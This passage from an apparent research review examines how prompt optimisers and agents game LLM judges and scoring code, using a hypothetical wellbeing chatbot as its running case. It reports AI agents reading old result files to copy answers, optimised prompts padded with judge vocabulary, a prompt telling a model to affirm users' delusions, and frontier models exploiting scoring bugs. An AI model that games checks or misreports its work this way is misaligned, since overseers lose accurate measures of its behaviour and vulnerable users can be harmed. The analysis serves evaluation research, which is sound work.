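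A prompt can lower $C$ without lowering $H$ because, as Wang and colleagues point out, any scoring rule gives the same score to many different behaviours. A judge may give full marks both to a chatbot that asks about suicide because it has noticed a hint and to one that asks at a fixed point in every conversation. Optimisation can also find such prompts in practice. Wahi cites a production system in which an optimised prompt scored well by copying the judge's vocabulary.

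The premise about ease of search is the most open to doubt. Wang and colleagues argue that superficial features are easier to produce than real quality, and for the wellbeing chatbot this is often plausible. Adding a caring sentence to the start of every reply takes one line of prompt, while teaching the chatbot to tell a warning sign from someone clearing out their late mother's flat takes many lines. But a two-sentence starting prompt leaves room for many real improvements. For example, an instruction to ask directly about suicidal thoughts will probably lower both $C$ and $H$. As the search continues, the optimiser uses up the easy improvements, while the judge's errors remain. On this reasoning, the premise is more likely to be true late in a run than early, and harm should fall at first and then level off or rise.

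### Luck in selection

Some of the winning prompt's advantage comes from chance. Suppose that 50 system prompts are equally good and that each truly passes 90% of cases. The developers try each prompt on 100 cases. A single prompt has only a 2.4% chance of passing 96 or more, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is about 70%. If $F(k)$ is the probability that a prompt fails at most $k$ of its 100 cases, the expected score of the best prompt is

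$$100 - \sum_{k=0}^{99} \bigl(1 - F(k)\bigr)^{50} \approx 96.$$

The developers would report a failure rate of 4% for a chatbot that fails 10% of the time, even though nothing is wrong with the judge and no prompt has exploited anything. With 1,000 cases per prompt, they would report about 8%. The calculation assumes that each prompt's luck is independent. If the developers test every prompt on the same cases, an unusually easy set raises every score, so less of the luck affects which prompt they choose.

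*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's worth. It is an example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law in David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification, in which the proxy differs from the goal and selecting on the proxy also selects for that difference. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this form with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. For the chatbot, the winning prompt might be one whose simulated users happened to state their troubles plainly.

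Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which the measured score is the true value $X$ plus independent noise $Z$ with an average of zero, and both follow a normal distribution. A candidate with a measured score of $\hat{x}$ then has an expected true value of

$$E[X] + \bigl(\hat{x} - E[X]\bigr)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

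If the prompts' true pass rates average 90% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and luck on 100 cases adds a standard deviation of 3 points, then a prompt that scores 96% has an expected true pass rate of $90 + 6 \times 4/13$, or 91.8%. If 96% is the highest score, that prompt is still the best one to pick, because the expected true pass rate rises with the score. Luck of this kind exaggerates the improvement, but on average it does not make the chosen prompt worse than the others.

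El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of heavily optimising a metric depends on how often the metric and the true goal differ by an extreme amount. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Harm is more likely when these differences have a long tail, meaning that very large ones are rare but not negligible.

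### Drift into conversations the judge was never checked on

Clinicians can check a judge only against a sample of conversations. An optimiser that keeps changing the prompt may eventually produce conversations unlike any in that sample. A judge that was accurate on the sample may be wrong about these new conversations. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

Among ordinary system prompts, those that make the chatbot ask more directly about safety may both score better and be better. But an optimiser could keep adding instructions to ask until, by the thirtieth revision, the chatbot asks about safety in every message, and a widower who only wanted to talk about his wife leaves the conversation. The judge may still raise the score if it learned from moderate examples to associate such questions with good care. Gao and colleagues describe a similar case, in which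 a reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better keeps favouring length even when extra length no longer helps.

*Embedded Agency* relates the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Someone who knows how noisy a test is can discount a high score in advance, as in the formula above. It is much harder to anticipate that a relationship will change abruptly outside the observed range. Testing the winning prompt on new cases would show whether its score was due to luck, because a lucky score would fall back towards 90%. If the same judge graded the new cases, however, the test would miss drift, because the judge would repeat its mistake.

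### Exploitation of a specific flaw

A judge can also make a particular error on ordinary conversations. The optimiser can exploit that error without producing unusual conversations or containing any representation of the error. As Wahi notes, keeping whatever scores well is enough to concentrate the chatbot's behaviour where the judge is wrong.

Some flaws come from mistaking a sign of safety for a cause of it, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law. In typical transcripts, conversations that the chatbot handles well may often end with the user saying they feel safe, so a judge may give credit for such endings. A prompt that tells the chatbot to ask everyone to confirm they are safe before leaving will produce more of these endings. Many people will say yes to end the conversation, and the score will rise without making anyone safer.

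*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the adversarial form as adversaries trying to game the chosen proxy. The chatbot equivalent would be a prompt that makes every reply say it follows clinical best practice, so that the judge raises the grade. This may not need a real adversary. An optimiser could arrive at such a prompt by trial and error, and a capable reflection model might infer from the judge's notes that the claim would help.

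The causal and adversarial forms both involve exploiting a specific flaw, and it can be hard to tell them from drift. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, warn that the four categories are only candidate analogues, and that diagnosing any one of them requires evidence of its mechanism. If $C$ has fallen since the last release while complaints have risen, any of the four could be responsible, or the users may have changed. Developers who suspect the sentence about best practice can delete it and grade the conversations again. If the judge's score worsened while ratings from clinicians who do not know which version they are reading stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the sentence was exploiting a flaw.

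### How true quality changes as optimisation continues

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of this effect in 2022, on models that are now very old. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of replies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

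They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ replies to the same message and the software returns the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. The gold scores fitted simple curves,

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = D\,(a - bD), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = D\,(a' - b'\log D),$$

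where $R$ is the gain over the original model and $D$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of replies has moved from where it started. The constants depend on the proxy. For best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $D = a/2b$, and by $D = a/b$ the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it at up to 60,000, where it still made accurate predictions.

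Larger proxies and more training data reduced the decline. The size of the model being optimised made little difference to where the peak fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to extremal failures. They did not expect adversarial failures, because their models were not capable enough, and they advise caution in extrapolating the curves to models that are. The experiment also does not measure any difference between the gold model's judgements and what people actually want.

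Khalaf and colleagues later worked out when a curve of this kind should appear. Their analysis covers best-of-$n$ and related methods, and starts by ranking replies by proxy score from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). With $n$ candidates, the density of the winner's rank $u$ is $nu^{n-1}$, which moves towards 1 as $n$ grows. What happens to true quality depends on how quality varies with rank. Take an invented case in which the average true quality of replies at rank $u$ is

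$$q(u) = u - 0.5\,u^{20}.$$

Quality rises with the proxy score for the lowest 89% of replies, then drops to 0.5 at the very top.

| Candidates | Average rank by proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.476 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 0.746 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 0.623 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.509 |

For quality curves that change direction at most once, Khalaf and colleagues' results give four possible outcomes. If quality rises with the proxy score throughout, more candidates always help, and if it falls throughout, any selection lowers quality. If it rises and then falls, as in the table, true quality improves up to a threshold and declines after it. If it falls and then rises, a little selection lowers true quality and a lot raises it. They state that the result holds for any bounded measure of quality, which is too strong. With $q(u) = u - u^{10} + 0.5u^{100}$, for instance, average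 quality rises to 0.53 at 3 candidates, drops to 0.31 at 50 and is back up to 0.46 at 1,000, so a developer who sees quality start to fall cannot be sure that it will keep falling.

The experiments also show that the decline depends on the proxy. Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on preference data, in some cases with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell. In others, selecting by the proxy lowered true reward from the start, so the best policy was not to select at all. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose and then fell with standard best-of-$n$, but improved steadily with a variant that is more cautious about high scores.

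Researchers disagree about how bad a result has to be to count as hacking. Khalaf and colleagues use the term for any decline past the peak, which in the table means everything beyond 8 candidates. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reserves it for results worse than the policy the optimisation started from. By that definition, even the result at 1,000 candidates would not count, since 0.509 is still above the starting value of 0.476. A team needs the first definition to decide when to stop an optimiser, but the second is enough to decide whether running it was better than leaving the prompt alone.

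### Choosing the most useful candidate that passes a safety check

Developers might hope to avoid the problem by using the safety metric only as a limit, since nothing would then reward the optimiser for improving the safety score beyond that limit.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied this arrangement for single replies. Software generates $N$ replies, removes those that a safety model rejects, and returns the one with the highest usefulness score. The safety model will wrongly accept a few unsafe replies. If some of them also get very high usefulness scores, choosing the maximum will tend to pick them out. In the extreme case where a fraction $\varepsilon$ of replies is unsafe but accepted, and these always outscore the safe ones, the probability of returning an unsafe reply is

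$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^N.$$

If one reply in a thousand is such a reply, the probability of drawing at least one is 0.1% with a single candidate and 63% with a thousand. The safety model's average accuracy has little effect on this probability.

In a less extreme simulation, 1% of candidates were unsafe but accepted, and their usefulness scores had more widely spread errors than those of safe candidates. The share of unsafe selections rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. Wachi and colleagues then tested real models on 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests and used a second classifier to decide which replies were actually unsafe. Going from one candidate to 256 raised the unsafe share from 9.1% to 13.4%. When they replaced only the model that scored usefulness, the unsafe share at 256 candidates was 6.8%.

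The usefulness score can therefore determine how safe the result is, even when the safety check stays the same. For the wellbeing chatbot, the risk would be greatest if the usefulness score favoured unsafe responses that a lenient judge passes, such as confident, detailed advice to someone in crisis. Prompt optimisers differ from this set-up because they use the scores of earlier candidates to generate new ones. Wachi and colleagues suspect that this feedback could amplify errors more than independent sampling does, but their results do not establish this.

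### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang and colleagues' Proxy Compression Hypothesis is a general explanation for failures like these. Human goals such as safety depend on many features of a situation. An evaluator compresses those features into one number, which loses some of what matters. Optimisation then amplifies the loss by pushing the system towards behaviour that scores well in areas the evaluator fails to measure. The system and the evaluator may also adapt to each other over repeated rounds, so that their shared blind spots persist.

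Scoring with an LLM judge simplifies the goal more than once. Clinicians reduce their understanding of safe care to a rubric, and a language model then applies its own interpretation of that rubric. Wang and colleagues say that training on AI feedback in general targets another model's approximation of human values rather than the values themselves.

The hypothesis comes from a survey and organises existing findings, so it does not predict how large the effect will be for a given judge. Wang and colleagues also call reward hacking an inevitable consequence of optimising through such a bottleneck, which goes further than the evidence. Wahi, who builds on the hypothesis, objects that compression alone does not prove that hacking must occur, because a single number can preserve the ordering a task requires. He also distinguishes a system adapting to a fixed judge from a system and a judge adapting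 to each other. If the wellbeing team keeps the same rubric throughout a run, only the prompt adapts. Once the team starts repairing the rubric after each bad result, later prompts adapt to the repairs, and a flaw it found last month may no longer be the one that matters.

### Whether rewriting prompts is safer than training weights

Training can adjust billions of numbers, while a prompt optimiser can change only a page or two of text, so prompt search may be the weaker method and exploit a flawed metric less. Wahi cites some evidence for this from a 2026 study, in which Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning was better at discovering loopholes than methods that left the weights unchanged. The study's widely quoted 25-fold difference comes from a single example about engagement on social media, and Wahi cautions against treating it as a general ratio.

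One way to make the argument precise is through distance. If a method can move the chatbot's behaviour only a little from where it started, there is a limit to how much the gap can grow. Let $K$ be the KL divergence between the new behaviour and the old, and suppose that the metric's error on any single reply lies within a range of width $M$. Wahi shows that the gap between measured and true scores, averaged over replies, can change by at most

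$$M\sqrt{K/2}.$$

If both scores run from 0 to 1, $M$ can be as large as 2, so even a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of 0.2. The bound applies equally to weights, selection and prompts, provided that somebody has measured $K$. Limiting the number of words in a prompt can't replace that measurement, because a short addition can change behaviour drastically, as the lines of trivia did in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment.

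The bound also gives only the worst case at a given divergence, and a method that diverges further may do less damage. Wahi gives an example of three possible replies that are equally likely at the start and equally good. The metric wrongly scores one of them 1 and the others 0, so it overstates quality by 1/3 on average. One method can shift the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a divergence of 0.280, but this lowers the overrated reply's probability to 0.15. Another can only raise the overrated reply's probability from 0.33 to 0.40, which increases the average error to 0.4 with a divergence of 0.013. Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from experiments in which reinforcement learning needed a far greater divergence than best-of-$n$ both to improve quality and to damage it. They advise against using divergence to compare methods.

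A second calculation by Wahi shows that the answer depends on where the flaw is. He assigns made-up probabilities and true scores to five possible replies and compares three simplified methods. The first represents weight training and can redistribute probability freely. The second is best-of-$n$. The third represents a prompt and can shift the probabilities only in a fixed direction and by a limited amount. Before any method is applied, the average true score is 0.31.

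When the metric overrates two replies that are poor and rare, the limited method ends with the highest true score, 0.60, because it cannot concentrate on the rare replies. Free redistribution peaks at about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40, and best-of-$n$ peaks at 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10. When the metric instead overrates a bad reply that is already common, the limited method's true score drops to 0.04 while its measured score rises to 0.87. These calculations use invented numbers, and real prompts do not shift probabilities so simply, but the results are enough to show that a weaker method is not always safer.

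The wellbeing chatbot could easily have a flaw of the second kind. Language models already produce a lot of warm, fluent sympathy, so a judge that scores sympathy as attention to risk would overrate something the chatbot does all the time. An optimiser would need to add only a sentence or two to the prompt to make the chatbot do it even more. The judge's written notes could speed this up if they describe the sympathy favourably, because the reflection model can copy their wording straight into the prompt.

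## How optimised prompts game their judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes eleven ways evaluations failed while Wahi ran prompt optimisers in production over several months. The production system mentioned earlier, whose optimised prompt copied its judge's vocabulary, was one of his. Most of his systems reviewed commercial contracts or checked clauses against company policy. An agent received a case, a judge or scoring script compared its output with a reference answer, and an optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt. In a separate loop, the optimiser rewrote the prompt of a judge that rates code, to bring its ratings closer to those of human engineers.

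### Using the judge's favoured wording

In the policy work, agents had to explain why a clause was a violation, and a judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. One clause set a revenue target in a services agreement, and the agent and the reviewer agreed that it did not belong there. The reviewer thought this was the wrong type of contract for such a clause, while the agent thought the contractor could not control the result. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a standard phrase.

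An optimiser can easily exploit a judge like this. In Wahi's loop, the optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at identifying defects. None of the suite sizes he lists could produce both percentages, so they may come from different sets of explanations.

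Some of the rise may have corrected earlier mistakes, since the judge had been failing sound explanations that lacked a particular phrase. But the new score measures the agent's reasoning no better than the old one, because the judge gives the preamble the same credit whether or not the reasoning after it is sound.

For the wellbeing chatbot, the equivalent would be a prompt that makes every reply begin with something like "I hear you, and your safety matters to me". A judge with a loosely worded rubric might count this as attention to risk. VERA-MH is harder to game this way because its judge answers specific questions, such as whether the chatbot asked an at-risk user directly about suicidal thoughts. A caring preamble would not satisfy that question, but a prompt could still do so by adding a stock question about suicidal thoughts to every third message.

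In *PrefPO* (2026), Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari estimated how often optimised prompts game their evaluation criteria, which they call "prompt hacking". They used a language model to check the prompts, and it flagged 85.8% of those produced by TextGrad and 37.2% of those produced by their own optimiser, PrefPO. In PrefPO, a model compares the outputs of two prompts, and only the prompt whose outputs are judged worse is revised. They suggest this gives a bad edit fewer chances to build on an earlier one. The researchers were evaluating their own method, and they acknowledge that no human checked the flags, so the true rates could be quite different. Even so, a rate near 85.8% would mean that optimisation routinely produces gaming on some tasks.

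### Leniency and surface features

Wahi could measure the judge's leniency only in the code-quality suite, where the judge and human experts both gave scores from 1 to 5. One program reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, so the program would eventually crash under load. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while the expert gave it 1. Another program never closed its event subscriptions, so its memory use kept growing. The judge gave it 4 overall and the expert gave it 2.

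A third program contained real passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge again gave it 4 and praised the error handling as defensive. It had found the relevant code but mistaken a fault for a safety feature, so an instruction to read more carefully would probably not have helped. A judge of crisis conversations could similarly mistake evasion for tact in a chatbot that changes the subject whenever a user mentions death.

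A judge can also get the relative importance of two faults wrong. In one contract, an agent identified the main violation, an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging a stray semicolon elsewhere.

Wahi reports no case in which an optimiser exploited the leniency in the code-quality suite. He argues that an error that always points the same way gives an optimiser something to exploit, whereas random errors partly cancel out. Reinforcement learning offers clearer examples of this exploitation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) prints replies from models that had learned to exploit the reward model that scored them. It labels several of them too long, including one about Christmas traditions and one about caring for cacti. Another, labelled overly cautious, opens with an apology, declines to give advice on self-harm,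 calls suicide an unacceptable way to cope and recommends healthier ways to manage stress. This could look like careful practice to a lenient judge, but a person with suicidal thoughts needs a direct question and a route to human help.

Length and detail can raise a score even while accuracy falls. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to write biographies under a reward with three components, two of which were detail and correctness. Its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while its correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The model had learned to add exact dates, award years and lists of invented examples, because the scoring method counted each as a separate factual claim. The overall score still looked high because, in a weighted sum, a large gain in one component can hide a loss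 in another.

Agreement with the user is another feature of this kind. Wang and colleagues describe how reward models come to score replies higher when they mirror the user's opinions, and how training then amplifies this tendency. In an evaluation of twelve models that they report, the larger ones were more sycophantic, apparently because they were better at inferring what the user already believed. In a wellbeing service, a sycophantic model could agree with a user who believes his family would be better off without him.

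These results come from training a model's weights, but prompt optimisers can exploit the same flaws. Wahi gives the example of a scorer that rewards length. Training can make replies longer, selection can keep the longest ones, and a rewritten prompt can tell the model to elaborate. These results don't show how strongly apologies or length affect a judge with a detailed clinical rubric. The VERA-MH judge probably has different weaknesses from a learned reward model, because it answers a series of narrow questions instead of returning a single number for a whole reply.

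### Breaking the scoring code

A score also depends on ordinary software that reads the judge's answer, fills in missing values and computes an average. In an early version of Wahi's loop for the code-quality judge, the optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge returned prose with no ratings, and the software silently entered a 3 for every quality.

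The loop chose prompts by mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's ratings and the reference ratings. The empty prompt lowered this error from 0.96 to 0.92 because its constant rating of 3 was, on average, slightly closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The software then promoted the empty prompt as the best candidate, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

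A small invented case shows why the metric allowed this. Suppose that human experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and that a generous judge rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the programs perfectly, but its mean absolute error is 1. A broken judge that gives every program a 3 has an error of only

$$\frac{|3-2| + |3-3| + |3-3| + |3-4|}{4} = 0.5,$$

although its ratings contain no information about which program is better.

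Scoring code can also reject good work. After one rewrite, an agent returned its findings as a list, which crashed the scoring script because it expected a different format. Depending on how the software handled the crash, the loop either stopped or recorded a pass rate of 0% for a prompt whose answers were correct.

Another script checked whether agents had quoted the right passage. It compared the words in the agent's quotation, $A$, with those in the reference, $B$, and passed the quotation if

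$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \ge 0.5.$$

Suppose the reference contains 40 different words, 12 of which contain the violation. An agent that quotes only those 12 scores 12/40, or 0.3, and fails. An agent that copies a 70-word clause containing the whole reference scores 40/70, or 0.57, and passes. Wahi reports that the rule failed correct quotations for leaving out boilerplate. An optimiser could raise the score by telling the agent to quote more than necessary.

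The wellbeing developers could have a similar problem if their software dropped every conversation whose grade it could not read. Conversations about suicide tend to be long and difficult, so a prompt that makes them even longer might push some past the judge's length limit. The average would then exclude them, and the score would rise because the chatbot had made some of its hardest conversations too long to grade.

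### Following wrong labels

A program converted human reviewers' feedback into the reference labels for the policy suites. If a record did not contain a particular piece of text, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses therefore went into the test set as compliant.

The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a false alarm. The optimiser then treated the false alarm as a failure to fix and deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's prompt, which improved the agent's score by stopping it from doing part of its job.

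The wrong answers in Melcer, Chen and colleagues' experiments did little damage, probably because those optimisers mostly learned general lessons about format and approach. The tax rules applied to a specific kind of case, and the wrong label singled them out. Most of Wahi's suites also had fewer than 20 cases, so a single label could shift the score a lot.

Someone could also corrupt the feedback on purpose, which *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) examines, but accidental errors are more likely for the wellbeing chatbot. Suppose the test gives the judge each persona's intended risk level. VERA-MH's simulated users sometimes seemed to clinicians to be less at risk than intended, so some users meant to be suicidal would seem only sad. The judge would mark the chatbot down for not asking them about suicide, and the optimiser would learn to make it ask every sad user about suicide.

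### Reading the answers

In Wahi's early tests, the agents could open files, and they worked in folders that held results from earlier runs. Some agents listed the folder's contents, opened the old result files and copied out the expected answer for the current case. One agent ended its recorded reasoning with "We will output this exact string."

These agents passed all 47 cases in a suite of contract cases. Without the file tools and the old results, the same agent passed 32, or 68.1%. The pattern was the same in six suites.

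| Suite | Cases | Passed with access to old results | Passed when isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 | 47 | 32 |
| Scope misclassification | 17 | 17 | 6 |
| Deliverables language | 17 | 17 | 12 |
| Template completeness | 18 | 18 | 15 |
| Co-employment risk | 19 | 19 | 15 |
| Policy placement | 9 | 9 | 8 |

Rerunning an unchanged suite typically changed the result by at most one case, so the difference on the last suite could be chance, but the 11-case difference on scope misclassification is too large to be.

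An error in the contract suite revealed the cheating. The reference answer for one case wrongly treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest reading of the contract would lead to that conclusion, so an agent that passed all 47 cases must have seen the reference answer.

The agents did this without instruction from the optimiser. A chatbot without file tools could not do the same, but an optimiser that records niche facts from test transcripts, as GEPA does, can put the answers into the prompt. If one simulated user mentions clearing out her garage and turns out to be at risk, the next prompt may tell the chatbot to ask about suicide whenever someone mentions a garage. The chatbot would then pass that test case without getting better at recognising risk.

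### How much weight the field study can bear

Wahi, the only author, uses these failures to argue for a system of checks that he designed. Nine of his ten suites consist of legal and commercial documents. All the agents and judges come from one model family, he ran each measurement once, and outsiders can't reproduce the results because the systems are internal. In the code-quality suite, engineers provided reference ratings for only 15 of the 54 code directories. A language model tuned to match their ratings provided the rest.

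He also warns against inferring how often such failures occur, since he recorded what he came across while doing other work. An optimisation run on his largest suite, which has 100 cases, finished without any of these problems, and he says this is what ordinarily happens.

The failures of code and labels generalise most easily to other settings. A parser that gives broken output a middling score will favour it in any domain where the real scores are worse. The results on wording and leniency depend on how a particular judge scores a particular kind of text, and he says that open-ended dialogue is untested.

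### Prompts that spell out the exploit

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (updated June 2026), Biddulph and Carroll of the MATS research programme for AI alignment tested GEPA on conversations. They deliberately used flawed reward functions to see whether the optimised prompts would describe the resulting behaviour in plain English. For comparison, they trained models on the same rewards with reinforcement learning.

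They built three settings. In one, the model answered multiple-choice questions, half of which came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. It was rewarded for following the hint where there was one and for answering correctly otherwise. In another, the model had to build chains of words, such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE (from "rock and roll" and "roll the dice"), and then criticise its own work. The language model that graded the chains could read this criticism and might reject a link that the model admitted was weak, so the model could score better by insisting that its work was correct. The wellbeing chatbot would have a similar incentive if its judge gave it credit for claiming to follow good practice.

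The third setting is the closest to the wellbeing chatbot. Simulated users described false or speculative ideas, such as a belief that someone was watching them. The model also received "memories" of each user's earlier conversations, which showed whether the user had followed AI advice without question or checked it with professionals such as doctors or lawyers. The reward favoured agreeing with the delusions of trusting users and correcting those of sceptical ones. Biddulph and Carroll meant this to represent what could happen if developers trained a model on users' approval.

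The optimised system prompt told the model to use the memories to decide whether the user was a sceptic or a believer. For a sceptic, the model was to say there was no scientific evidence, explain the belief in terms of psychology or stress, and suggest therapy. For a believer, it was to say the suspicion was true, cite covert surveillance or quantum mechanics, and recommend encryption or shielding. Both replies were to sound serious, empathetic and professional. The prompt also called for heavy use of bold type and a fixed paragraph order, and stated that its purpose was to maximise reward.

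Anyone who read that prompt would see that it was dangerous. Across all three settings, a significant majority of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent exploitation of the reward also described the exploit. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, Biddulph and Carroll instead read the reasoning that each model wrote before its answer. At similar rates of exploitation, this reasoning described the exploit less consistently. In the delusion setting, the models only sometimes acknowledged in their reasoning that they did not believe what they were telling the user, and they very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

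The comparison somewhat favours prompts. A prompt optimiser has to write its strategy into the prompt, whereas a trained model can follow a learned strategy without stating it. The researchers chose settings where a model can exploit the reward without reasoning about it first, and they expected written reasoning to reveal least in such settings. In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, so some of what the trained models learned may be hard to express as an instruction.

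A prompt can also omit an exploit that the model already uses. In an early version of the word-chain setting, the model often skipped the self-criticism before any optimisation, so a prompt did not need to tell it to. Biddulph and Carroll had to strengthen the request for criticism before the setting worked as a test. If the wellbeing chatbot's underlying model already tends to offer reassurance rather than difficult questions, and the judge rewards this, the optimiser does not need to add an instruction to do so.

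Other harmful instructions look harmless. When a language model edited the prompts to remove the exploits, it sometimes left fragments that still caused them, though less often. One fragment told the agent to use words like "Neurological", "Quantum" and "Surveillance". This tended to make the agent support users' delusions with pseudoscience, even though the fragment didn't tell it to agree with anyone.

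The experiment shows how an optimiser behaves when the reward openly favours harm. It is weaker evidence about whether an optimiser would find a small, accidental flaw in a carefully written safety rubric. The preamble in Wahi's study did exploit an accidental flaw, because nobody had planted the judge's preference for certain words. It is also harder for a reader to spot, since an instruction to open each explanation with standard terminology could pass for good professional style. A clinician might approve a similar instruction in a wellbeing prompt.

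### Cheating by the agent's own model

An optimiser games its judge by changing the prompt, so a developer can look for the gaming there. A model can also cheat on its own initiative, as Wahi's agents did when they opened the old result files. The two problems need different checks, because a model with a harmless prompt can still cheat.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code or subverted the task set-up. The models disavowed such strategies when asked, which suggests that they had not misunderstood the task. A year later, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research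 Institute, adds that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when easier routes are closed to them.

Measured rates of exploitation depend heavily on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 exploited the scoring in 0.0% of runs in all four task families. Models trained mostly with reinforcement learning for reasoning, such as o3 and R1-Zero, had higher rates in every family. The benchmark links tasks into chains of up to seven steps. Exploitation was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four and jumped at five. The fifth and sixth steps involve hidden data or a recomputation by the grader, so longer chains differ in the kind of work as well as the amount. A rate of 0.0% therefore describes a model's behaviour only on the tasks tested. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and AISI's more recent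 finding is a reason not to assume that newer ones are honest.

Instructions also affect this behaviour, so an optimiser can influence it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) put five models into simple games such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, with a hidden solution and a bug that they could exploit. The instructions either gave only the rules, told the model to follow them, or explicitly forbade hacking. All five models hacked less often with the second kind of instruction than with the first, and least often with the third, although the effect was weaker than the researchers had expected.

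Suppose a contract agent's prompt forbids it to open files unrelated to the case, and it passes 32 of 47 cases without cheating. The optimiser tries a shorter prompt that happens to leave out the prohibition. The agent now finds the old results and passes all 47, so the optimiser keeps the shorter prompt. The agent's model cheated, but selection on the score made the cheating permanent. In a more direct version from Wahi's records, his checks blocked three rewrites that told an agent to read files or run commands. Such an instruction may be meant to give the agent more information, but it can also lead the agent to the answers.

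All of these tests use agents that write code, play games or work with files, where cheating usually leaves a record such as an opened file. The wellbeing chatbot can only converse, so its closest equivalent to this cheating would be to recognise a simulated user and behave more carefully than it would with a real one. This might be possible with VERA-MH's simulated users, which were only moderately realistic. The transcript would show good care and no sign of cheating.

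## Harms that the cost function does not score

A judge can apply its rubric correctly and still miss a harm that the rubric doesn't cover. Suppose the wellbeing chatbot's developers had a judge that always assessed suicide risk correctly. The optimiser might still select a prompt that makes the chatbot such easy company that a lonely user stops phoning his sister. The score would not reflect this harm, because the rubric has no question about the user's other relationships.

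This is different from gaming. Write $H_s(p)$ for the harm that the cost function is meant to score and $H_o(p)$ for the harm that it omits, so that true harm is $H = H_s + H_o$. When an optimiser games the metric, $C$ falls by more than $H_s$ does. When a harm is missing from the metric, $C$ can match $H_s$ exactly, and the change in true harm is still

$$\Delta H = \Delta C + \Delta H_o.$$

The optimiser gets no information about $\Delta H_o$, the change in omitted harm. Omitted harm may rise, or it may fall along with the cost if the instructions that reduce suicide risk also make the chatbot more careful in other ways. A more accurate judge makes gaming harder but does not address omitted harm.

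### One optimiser, three metrics

*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* tests how much the choice of metric matters. The researchers ran TextGrad for 50 steps from the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", using GPT-4.1 both to answer requests and to rewrite the prompt. They gave the optimiser only harmful requests, 100 in total, from the public collection HarmBench. They then measured how often the chatbot gave a harmful response to 300 other HarmBench requests. They repeated this with three metrics, none of which explicitly measured harm.

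| Metric given to the optimiser | Harmful responses at the start | Highest rate during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, from a general reward model | 7% | 5% |
| Correctness, from the same reward model | 8% | 27% |
| Helpfulness, from a model that separates it more strictly from harmlessness | 8% | 24% |

With the general helpfulness score, the optimiser rewrote the prompt to prioritise safety right after the first batch of requests, although it was instructed only to improve helpfulness. The researchers' explanation is that this score already partly reflects harmlessness, so a prompt that refuses dangerous requests can do well on it. A correctness score rewards accurate content, and refusals contain very little content, so a prompt that produces fewer refusals presumably scores better, whatever the answers could be used for.

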